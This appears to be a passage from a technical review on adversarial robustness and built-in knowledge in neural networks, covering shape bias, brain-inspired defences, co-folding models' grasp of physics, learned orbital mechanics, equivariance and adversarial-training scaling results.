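If people are more robust than networks, it may be because they rely on different visual features. Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's cracked grey skin. People almost always named the shape, while four networks tended to name the texture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), the researchers proposed that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on overall shape. They argued that a network could in principle recognise ImageNet's objects by texture alone. Standard training would then do little to make it learn shapes.

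A similar test used 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. VGG-19, an older convolutional network, ranked the shape's label first for only 5 of them and 209th on average (*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*).

Tests with conflicting cues show which cue influences a network more, but not how much the network uses the other. Suppose a network adds 0.6 to a category's score for a matching texture and 0.5 for a matching shape. It will label every cat with elephant skin an elephant, although it relies on shape almost as much as on texture. Burgert and colleagues raised this problem in 2025, and Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) accept it as a caveat to their own results in *The Shape of Events*. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of cue at a time, they found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape.

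Local shape means short stretches of contour, such as the curve of an ear, and global shape means how these stretches fit together. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes experiments that separated the two. In one, the researchers took silhouettes that networks had classified correctly and scrambled their parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept many of the local edges. They concluded that networks use local contours but seem to have no access to global shape.

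A much larger study, by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It compared people with more than 200 networks of very different designs, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were plain black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some contained many small objects packed together, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the typical outline. None of the networks matched the human pattern across all conditions, and all did worse than people when only the silhouette was available, as the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz reported in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Because the designs varied so much, convolution alone is unlikely to be the cause.

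However, silhouettes are a narrow test. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours, shading and shadows also reveal an object's shape.

### Does a preference for shape protect a network?

Kihara and colleagues gave a network a preference for shape with the help of event cameras, sensors that record only changes in brightness and therefore pick up edges more reliably than surfaces. They took a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet as a teacher. A ResNet-34 then learned to classify the ordinary photographs by minimising

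(1 − α) · (error on the correct label) + α · T² · (difference from the teacher's probabilities)

where α sets the teacher's influence and T, here 3, softens the probabilities so that the less likely categories also count. With α = 0.2, the network's choices on conflicting images moved close to those of people. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7% on colour photographs but rose from 62.4% to 64.6% on grey ones.

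The network gained slight protection against attacks. It was more accurate than an ordinary one under FGSM and PGD at budgets up to only 1/255, and Kihara and colleagues claim nothing beyond that. They did not test it with AutoAttack. They also note that adversarial training reduces reliance on texture as a side effect, so a link between shape preference and robustness across networks could arise because robustness produces the preference.

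*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) recommends designing networks that combine local texture with global shape, which may be a better aim than forcing them to choose between the two. The paper tests networks on pairs of pictures made from the same pieces in different arrangements, so only the arrangement distinguishes the objects. Networks that did well on these pairs were also more robust to noise.

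### A fixed model of the first visual area

Engineers can also copy the brain's machinery directly. VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, in front of an ordinary network. Its filters are small striped patches called Gabor functions:

G(u, v) = exp( −(u² + v²) / 2s² ) · cos( 2πfu )

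Here u and v are positions across and along the stripes, s is the size of the patch, and f is how closely the stripes are spaced. The designers chose the filters to match measurements from primates and kept them fixed during training. Some units combine two filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. If the filters output a and b, the unit outputs √(a² + b²), which hardly changes when an edge moves slightly. The model then adds random noise that grows with the response, as in real neurons.

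Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* that this combination of unlearned filters and random firing protected image classifiers. They add that the way the noise interacts with the geometry of the network's internal activity could explain the effect. If so, the filters may account for only part of the protection. An attacker can compute gradients through fixed filters just as through learned ones, but the noise can hide the gradient from an attacker who does not average over many runs.

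### Noise with a structure

Preble and colleagues studied the noise on its own. When an animal sees the same picture twice, neurons in its cortex respond differently each time, and the differences are correlated between neurons. To imitate this, the researchers first trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. They recorded a layer's activity x for each clean picture and x′ for an altered version, and then added random noise to that layer with covariance

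C = a · Cov( x′ − x )

The covariance records how strongly each unit varies and which units vary together, and *a* sets the overall strength of the noise. If attacks tend to raise two units at once, the noise also raises and lowers them together. Finally, the researchers froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean pictures with the noise switched on, so the later layers learned to ignore variation in the directions that attacks exploit.

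The table compares this structured noise with uncorrelated noise that varies in strength from unit to unit, and with noise that is the same for all units. The average strength was equal within each row. The attacks had a budget of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

| Test on Fashion-MNIST | Structured noise | Uncorrelated, varying strength | Uncorrelated, equal strength | No noise |
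|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD (a PGD variant from AutoAttack) | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |

Randomness alone does not explain the first row, because equally strong unstructured noise gave only 4%. But structured noise lies in the directions an attack uses, so it may also disturb the attacker's gradient more. Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging the gradient over repeated draws of the noise, and without this, 33% may be too high. The blur and rotation results are easier to trust because neither method uses a gradient.

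Noise derived from one kind of natural change, such as blur or rotation, gave little or no protection against most others, so the network mainly became robust to the changes its designers had shown it. Noise derived from one attack, however, did help against others. At a budget of 0.18, the network kept 33% accuracy under AutoPGD when its noise was derived from pictures with random speckle, compared with 25% when the noise was derived from AutoPGD itself.

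On the same benchmark, adversarial training kept 74% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for structured noise. Even adding plain noise to the input pictures generally protected better than structured noise at low and medium budgets. Stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Preble and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and acknowledge that a brain could not shape its noise by comparing labelled pairs of clean and altered images.

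### Guidance from brain recordings

Recordings of brain activity let engineers copy the brain without knowing which of its features matter. In a method called neural guidance, a convolutional network learns to classify ImageNet photographs while an extra term in the loss trains the activity in its second-to-last layer to resemble recorded human brain activity. Shao and colleagues analysed networks guided by activity from seven areas of the ventral stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects.

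The guided networks were more accurate than an ordinary one under PGD attacks at a range of budgets, and guidance from later visual areas helped more than guidance from V1. Networks guided by random signals, or by the brain's response to a different photograph, did not show this advantage, so it is unlikely that any extra term in the loss would have worked. Randomness cannot explain the gain either, because guidance acts only during training and adds no noise to the finished network. Hidden gradients are harder to rule out because robustness was measured with PGD, not AutoAttack.

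One popular explanation was that guided networks rely more on low spatial frequencies, the broad patterns of light and dark that remain when a picture is blurred. A rival explanation involved a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe. Noise in this band makes it hard for people to recognise objects, while noise at other frequencies has little effect.

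To find out which frequencies a network relies on, Shao and colleagues attacked it and split the resulting image changes into frequencies. An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, so it concentrates on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. Across the guided and control networks, robustness increased with reliance on the middle band (a rank correlation of 0.98) and on the lowest frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87).

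The researchers then built in each preference directly. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training photographs with versions that kept only the chosen band intact. In the other bands, they preserved the strength of every wave but shifted its position at random, which destroys the shapes.

- A preference for the middle band made networks less robust, and a stronger preference made them worse.
- A preference for low frequencies helped a little, although it changed the networks' reliance on frequencies far more than neural guidance had.
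- Training with both kinds of picture left networks less robust than ordinary training.

Despite the correlation of 0.98, Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning to represent images as the brain does, not the cause of the benefit. To check this, they measured how differently the brain responds to each pair of images, did the same for each network, and compared the two sets of differences. The networks with built-in frequency preferences were hardly more brain-like than an ordinary one. Earlier work had also found that copying only the coarse geometry of human responses reproduced the benefit qualitatively.

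The useful knowledge may therefore be about which images belong close together, knowledge that Ilyas and colleagues thought networks lack. Shao and colleagues compared guided networks only with ordinary and control networks, so it is still unclear how valuable this knowledge is compared with adversarial training.

### Training on an infant's view of the world

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with weak colours, and their vision improves over months and years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) train networks on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improve in a similar way. Because the early images lack fine texture, a network has to begin with coarse shapes, which could counter the tendency to learn the easiest feature first. They report that this training makes networks more robust and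 more reliant on shape.

This method, too, changes only the training images, so the finished network needs no random component that could confuse an attacker. However, the results of Shao and colleagues raise doubts about how it works. One of their low-frequency conditions, which imitated the mixture of blur in human visual experience, improved robustness only modestly. Adding filtered images to the training set did not improve it at all. If developmental training makes networks much more robust, the order of the images or the changes in contrast and colour probably matter as well as the blur.

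### Oscillating units

The highest robust accuracy for a brain-inspired network comes from Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network replaces ordinary units with oscillators that influence one another, as groups of neurons in the brain do when they fire in rhythm. In the successful version, the state of each oscillator is a point on a circle, which an angle θ can describe. In its simplest form, the rule for updating the angle is

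change in θᵢ = ωᵢ + (push from the image) + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · sin( θⱼ − θᵢ )

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's own speed, and Jᵢⱼ, which the network learns, is how strongly oscillator j pulls on oscillator i. This pull can bring a disturbed oscillator back towards its neighbours. Suppose an attack pushes one oscillator 40° away from a neighbour that stays in place. With J = 0.2 and no other influences, the gap shrinks to about 33° after one update and 21° after three. Each of the network's three blocks runs three updates.

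The researchers first train the network without labels, teaching it to predict its internal representation of one altered view of a photograph from its representation of another. They then train it on labelled photographs in the standard way, without attacks. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 0.3% |
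| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.0% | 0.2% |
| Oscillators | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining | 86.8% | 76.6% |

Pretraining did not help the ResNet-50, so most of the gain comes from the oscillators. Pretraining the oscillator network also raised its average accuracy across 15 kinds of image damage, such as fog and blur, from 80.7% to 82.6%.

The oscillators start at random angles, so Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which consists of two gradient-based attacks and averages the gradient over 20 runs. A network with fixed starting angles scored 76.8%, so randomness is unlikely to explain the robustness.

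The evidence on hidden gradients is less reassuring. In the network's favour, Square Attack left accuracy at 81.8%, higher than the gradient-based attacks did, and PGD became slightly more effective with more steps. But when the researchers designed attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and applied them to the oscillator network, accuracy fell to 70.6%. These attacks used no information about the oscillators, yet they did more damage than attacks that followed the oscillator network's own gradient, so the gradient-based attacks must have missed many adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

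This also weakens the comparison with adversarial training. Two leading networks on RobustBench kept 73.7% and 75.3% under the standard AutoAttack, slightly less than 76.6% but more than 70.6%. However, training the oscillator network takes about 358 times less computation than training the network that kept 73.7%. Habibi and colleagues also compare their result with DiffPure's first published figure, which dropped under later attacks.

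The effect is also fragile. When each oscillator moved in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. The researchers suspect that the extra dimensions let an attack avoid the pull of neighbouring oscillators, but they have no theory that predicts which settings will work. Five runs of the main version gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, but in a wider search, two runs listed with identical settings had robust accuracies of 75.9% and 30.1%.

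## When physical laws are left for the network to learn

Nobody can write down everything the brain knows about seeing, so a network that copies part of that knowledge may have copied the wrong part. It is easier to test whether a network has learned a physical law, such as Newton's law of gravitation or the repulsion between positive charges, because we can write the law down. Researchers can change something the law depends on, work out what should happen, and compare that with the network's prediction.

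### Emptying and filling a protein's pocket

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and many drugs work by binding in a pocket in it. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the positions of the protein's atoms together with those of the bound molecule, or ligand, an approach called co-folding. It is a diffusion model that starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. On a standard test it placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

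Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked whether this accuracy comes from having learned how atoms attract and repel each other. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main case was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding pocket hold ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups.

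The researchers replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains come closest to ATP in three ways. In the first version, they used glycine, which has almost no side chain and so removes the contacts that hold ATP. In the second, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so it fills the pocket. In the third, they replaced each of the 11 with an amino acid very different in size and polarity. In a separate test, they left the protein unchanged and replaced ATP's phosphates with positively charged groups. They also simulated the forces between the atoms to estimate how likely the ligand was to stay bound.

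| Change | Probability of staying bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| Contacts removed (glycine) | 42% | ATP in the pocket, in much the same position |
| Pocket filled (phenylalanine) | 0% | ATP fully inside the pocket in two models, still drawn to it in the others |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP in the pocket, in much the same position |
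| Three positive groups on the ligand | 0% | Partly displaced in two models, almost unmoved in two |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation also left ATP bound 42% of the time. Without side chains in the way, ATP can still enter the pocket and touch the protein's backbone. The models failed much more clearly when the pocket was filled, and some even placed atoms on top of each other to keep ATP there.

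All four models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the replacements on MEK1, an enzyme whose structure with this particular ligand was in none of the training sets. Three models put the ligand in nearly the same position every time, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein. The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 alone on 285 complexes. Among its confident predictions, 78% put the ligand within 2 ångströms of the original position without changes, and between 42% and 52% did with them. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to the changes, but in most of the cases it had right, it leaves the ligand where it was.

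A test with glucose shows that a model can also predict too soon that a molecule will stop binding. The researchers added methyl groups to the sugar one at a time, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it. In the simulation, the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two. Chai-1 placed it outside the pocket after the first methyl group was added, while Boltz-1 still placed it close to the pocket after the last.

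### Adversarial in a different sense

Earlier attacks on AlphaFold 2 searched for small mutations that cause a large change in the predicted structure. Masters and colleagues also designed inputs to make the models fail, so they call their tests adversarial, but they chose the changes using chemical principles instead of a search. These changes are large and alter the correct answer. The failures therefore resemble those of the digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested, which kept their answer even when an image had been changed so that people saw a different digit.

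Masters and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the models' inputs. Most co-folding models receive the protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences from a database, and often known structures of similar proteins. Replacing 11 amino acids probably leaves the alignment and the known structures unchanged, so most of the input still describes a protein that binds ATP. Relying on related proteins is a shortcut in the sense used for Waterbirds. Relatives of an ATP-binding protein nearly always bind ATP in nature, so a model that relies on them will be right until somebody changes the pocket.

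Other work compares predictions with laboratory measurements of structure instead of simulations. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) finds that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 have limited accuracy in predicting how much a single mutation deforms a protein, especially when the mutation is highly disruptive. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy on a protein–ligand complex depends strongly on how similar the complex is to the training data.

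However, these models have learned some physics. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) explored the range of structures that are plausible according to Boltz-2. The model produced physically realistic changes of shape, but was biased towards crystal-like structures close to its training data.

### A network that predicts orbits without gravity

The physics of protein binding may be too hard to learn from the available structures. Planetary orbits are much simpler, and a computer can generate as many as training requires. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with a squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves every planet where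 it was.

The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics. In that theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything that happens next. Together they form the state. A network that organises orbits by their state should treat two orbits with similar states alike when it learns a new task. The researchers checked this in five steps:

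1. They made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In each set, the number to predict was a different simple function of the state.
2. They trained a separate copy of the network further on each set.
3. They gave all 100 copies the same new orbits.
4. For pairs of orbits, they measured how similar the copies' predictions were.
5. They compared the results with those of a reference model that received the true state directly.

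The network did poorly. Its copies often gave similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

A second test asked for the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of the correct force, then ran a program that searches for a formula to match its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. Such a program always returns some formula, so the network need not have been using any of these. But the same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from a simple method that knew the true state.

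Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why such rules are enough for prediction. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal moves. After further training to draw the board, the networks often drew a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the correct one. The original training objective required only the moves, so the networks could meet it without keeping track of every piece.

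### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own list of numbers, random at first. The network had to learn from data which intervals were close together, such as 3,000 and 3,001, and it never learned this precisely. Without accurate distances, it could not compute a force that depends on them.

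Liu and colleagues instead gave a small transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to past positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two. For a short time step Δt, the next position r is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun.

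When the network could use only two positions, the researchers could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). With 100 positions, they could read the force less accurately (about 0.9), but they could also read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse (0.998). The 100-position network seemed to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue it, as Johannes Kepler might have done. It also predicted ordinary orbits more accurately than the two-position network, which computed forces, because using many points averages out the noise.

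So the network with the better physics had the worse test score. The order might reverse if a collision knocked the planet onto a new path. After two steps, a network that uses only the last two positions would have no data from the old orbit, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would still be using points from before the collision. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, though they speculate that a model must capture the mechanism to predict truly unfamiliar cases. Their network would fail if the sun's mass changed, because GM was the same in every training example.

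The limit of two positions builds in only a modest piece of knowledge, that the future depends on the present and not on the distant past. The network still has to find the law of gravity. Pablo Lemos and others, whose work Vafa and colleagues cite, built in more. They put Newton's laws of motion into a network's architecture and recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

### Building in symmetry at scale

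Lill argues in the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics* that it would be better to build the laws of physics and chemistry into future models. The history of AlphaFold seems to suggest otherwise. AlphaFold 2 had built-in geometric structure and carefully tuned penalties for impossible bonds. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) dropped both in AlphaFold 3, which they describe in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The new model learns from randomly rotated structures instead of having equivariance to rotation built in, yet it predicts protein complexes more accurately than AlphaFold 2.

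This shows that a co-folding model can be very accurate without built-in equivariance, but not that removing equivariance helped, because the designers also introduced diffusion, simplified the treatment of related sequences and changed the training data. Equivariance would not have prevented the failures with ATP either. It guarantees that rotating the input protein rotates the prediction in the same way, but it doesn't make the model account for the repulsion between positive charges.

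Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, isolated the effect better. Their task was to predict the motion of rigid objects that fall and collide. They compared a standard transformer with one that was equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections, and varied the computation used for training by a factor of 1,000. If C is the number of arithmetic operations, the lowest error they could expect was

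standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

At the smallest budget, 10¹⁶ operations, the standard network's error is about 2.3 times as large, and at the largest, 10¹⁹, about 1.8 times. The gap may not be shrinking, because the exponents are uncertain enough that they could be equal.

The equivariant network's lead grew with less training data, but the standard network caught up when it trained on randomly rotated and shifted examples, going through the data thousands of times. Comparing the networks by number of operations also favors the equivariant network, because it used the hardware less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues also built some physics into both networks by making them move each object as a rigid whole, which substantially improved their accuracy.

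For forces between atoms, the advantage of symmetry may grow with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained several architectures on up to 34 million examples and found that error fell faster with computation in those with more symmetry built in. If one network's error falls as C^−0.2 and another's as C^−0.3, where C is the amount of computation, a thousandfold increase in C divides the first error by about 4 and the second by about 8. The result also held when they measured computation by training time instead of number of operations. The architectures differed in more than symmetry, but within one of them, a more detailed representation of directions also made error fall faster with computation.

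Both studies measured error on new examples from the same source as the training data. They show that symmetry makes learning more efficient, but they do not test how a network responds to an intervention, as Masters and colleagues did.

### Penalising violations

Penalizing a network for violating a symmetry is easier than designing a new architecture that enforces it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh rotated each molecule at random, rotated the correct forces to match, and added the network's error on these copies to its loss. This did not seem to provide the same benefits as building rotational symmetry into the network. The penalty is a soft bias in Wilson's sense, meaning that it discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

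*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) is more favourable to learned symmetry. It uses an additional network during training to encourage equivariance. When the number of training examples rose from 1 million to 4 million, violations of the symmetry fell by 48% and performance improved by 40% to 60%. The extra data alone would have produced some of that improvement, but the paper argues that it doesn't explain all of it.

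### Correcting the prediction

Engineers can also leave the trained network as it is and repair its output, which often contains errors. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, gave AlphaFold 3 five attempts at each of 66 targets from a prediction contest. For 26% of the targets, all five attempts broke a basic rule, for instance by putting two atoms in the same place or distorting a ring.

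A computer can check such rules without knowing the true structure. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues therefore corrected the structure during the last 40 of the diffusion model's 200 steps. Their program pushes overlapping atoms apart and restores the ligand's bond lengths and angles, but moves no atom by more than 0.45 ångströms at a time. The network undoes about 92% of each correction at the next step, but the remainder accumulates. On the targets that needed the most correction, overlap between chains in the network's own proposals fell by 80%, whereas it rose by 12% without the corrections. On five benchmarks, the corrections made all predictions by Boltz-2 and a similar model, OpenFold-3, physically valid with no loss of accuracy.

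A structure can be valid and still be wrong. The corrections contain no rule about electric charge, so they don't push a positively charged ligand out of a positively charged pocket. *AtomSteer* (2026), which steers Boltz-2 in a similar way, shows the same limit. It raised the share of valid structures from 51.0% to 93.4% on one benchmark. On complexes published after Boltz-2's training data ended, it kept its advantage over an older steering method in arranging atoms around double bonds, where it enforces a rule. But it placed fewer ligands correctly on these newer complexes, as did every other method tested.

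## How far data, scale and adversarial training can replace built-in knowledge

AlphaFold 3 has less geometry built in than AlphaFold 2, yet it predicts protein complexes more accurately. Many AI researchers think that built-in knowledge is usually useful while data and computing power are scarce, and that training on a larger scale later replaces it. If the same is true of robustness, networks that people can fool today mainly need more training.

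### Sutton and Marcus on built-in knowledge

*The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), is the best-known statement of this view. He argues that building in what researchers know about a task always helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off. As computing power gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, through search or learning, eventually overtake the systems with built-in knowledge. For example, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, and in speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods of discovery and leave out knowledge of such things as space, objects and symmetries. He acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances.

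The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, had argued the opposite a year earlier. He describes the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Google DeepMind described its Go program AlphaGo Zero as a blank slate because it learned without human games. Marcus objects that its programmers built in the rules, the board, convolution and a method for searching through possible moves. They also built in the symmetries of the Go board, which they left out of the chess version. He lists ten things that AI systems may need from the start, including causality and ways to represent objects, places and paths.

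Sutton and Marcus each count Go as evidence for their own side, because Sutton regards tree search as a general method and Marcus regards it as innate structure. They disagree more clearly about whether to build in knowledge of things such as objects and causes. Marcus admits that his positive case is the weaker part of his argument, since he knows of no systematic search for innate knowledge that helps across many tasks. Both judge systems mainly by their performance under ordinary conditions, so robustness needs a separate test.

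### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the obvious general method for making a network robust. It replaces the average loss on the training images with the average loss after the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The bars with the ∞ sign denote the largest change to any pixel value. At every training step, PGD searches for a change δ that raises the loss, and gradient descent then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed image. The attack takes most of the computing time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with ten PGD steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

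Like the definition of an adversarial example, the formula assumes that no permitted change alters the right answer, though it contains no facts about birds or trucks. The designer has to supply the knowledge of which changes are harmless, because labelled photographs are not enough to determine it.

The choice of which changes to train against also limits what the network learns. Engstrom and colleagues found that training on small pixel changes did little to protect against rotations, and Tramèr and colleagues found that training on large changes teaches a network to ignore differences that matter. Adversarial training therefore still needs one piece of human knowledge, about which inputs count as similar, and the network has to learn the rest from data.

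### The price in examples

A network that has to learn robustness from examples may need far more data than ordinary training requires. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly even under attack, but classified 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of clean ones.

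They explain the gap with a simple model. Each input is a list of d numbers,

x = y · θ* + σ · z

where y is the label (+1 or −1), θ* is a fixed pattern of length √d, z is random noise and σ is the noise level. To learn from a single example, one can use w = y · x as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ* is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. Each weight is then mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 entries. For a new input, the score favours the right class by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. The absolute weights sum to about 40,700, so an attacker who changes every entry of the input by 0.25 can lower the score by about 10,200, enough to overturn roughly half of the answers.

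More examples remove this weakness. If the classifier averages 25 examples, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1, and the sum of the absolute weights falls to about 11,700. The same attack then lowers the score by only 2,900, which leaves nearly every answer unchanged.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number n of examples needed for robustness lies between

c · ε² · √d / log d and c′ · ε² · √d

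where c and c′ are constants, the noise is close to the highest level at which one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, and ε is not too small. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, so no clever method can avoid it. The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, but this is only a rough guide, because photographs are not round clouds of noise.

The proof assumes that the learner knows nothing about θ* in advance. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with prior information could need fewer examples, and they give a second model where this happens. In that model, every entry of the input is either 1 or −1, and a linear classifier also needs many examples to become robust. But if the classifier first rounds every entry to the nearer of the two values, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough.

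The idea also works on real images that resemble this model. Handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a digit classifier with a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels. The network then needed significantly fewer examples to become robust, although the original network could have learned the same thresholds. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the layer made no significant difference, so built-in knowledge can replace data only if it is true of the images.

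### The price in parameters

Robustness may also require larger networks. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved what they call a law of robustness. It concerns the Lipschitz constant L, which is the steepest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, then L is at least about

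√( n · d / p )

A smooth fit, with L near 1, therefore takes about n · d parameters, whereas n parameters can be enough for a fit of any kind. The proof assumes that a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as is the case for high-dimensional Gaussian data. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Choose one smooth function before seeing the data. The probability that it happens to match the noise in n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
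2. A network with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions.
3. One of these functions is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L².

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n · d is about 1.5 × 10⁸. By this estimate, a network with 1.5 million parameters that fits the noise must be at least ten times too steep. The true requirement is probably lower, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so images vary in fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

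Meeting the requirement does not guarantee robustness on new images. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to the difference between robust error on test data and on training data. If σ² is the noise in the labels, R the average squared error on clean training data and ρ the attacker's L2 budget, this difference is at least

σ² − ( √R + L · ρ )²

If a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 fits every training label exactly, an attack that moves each input by at most ρ = 0.1 can raise its squared error on the training examples to at most (Lρ)² = 0.01. If the label noise has variance σ² = 0.04, the network's average squared error on new examples is at least 0.04 even without an attack, because the noise is unpredictable. A large, smooth network can therefore look more robust in training than it is in use.

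The law also depends heavily on its assumption about the data. According to More and colleagues, the version that holds for any distribution guarantees only that L grows at least as fast as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this version barely constrains an image network.

### What scale has achieved on CIFAR-10

The measured gains are large. The table gives the best known robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, as listed by RobustBench. The three networks labelled WideResNet-70-16 have the same basic convolutional design.

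| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | yes | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

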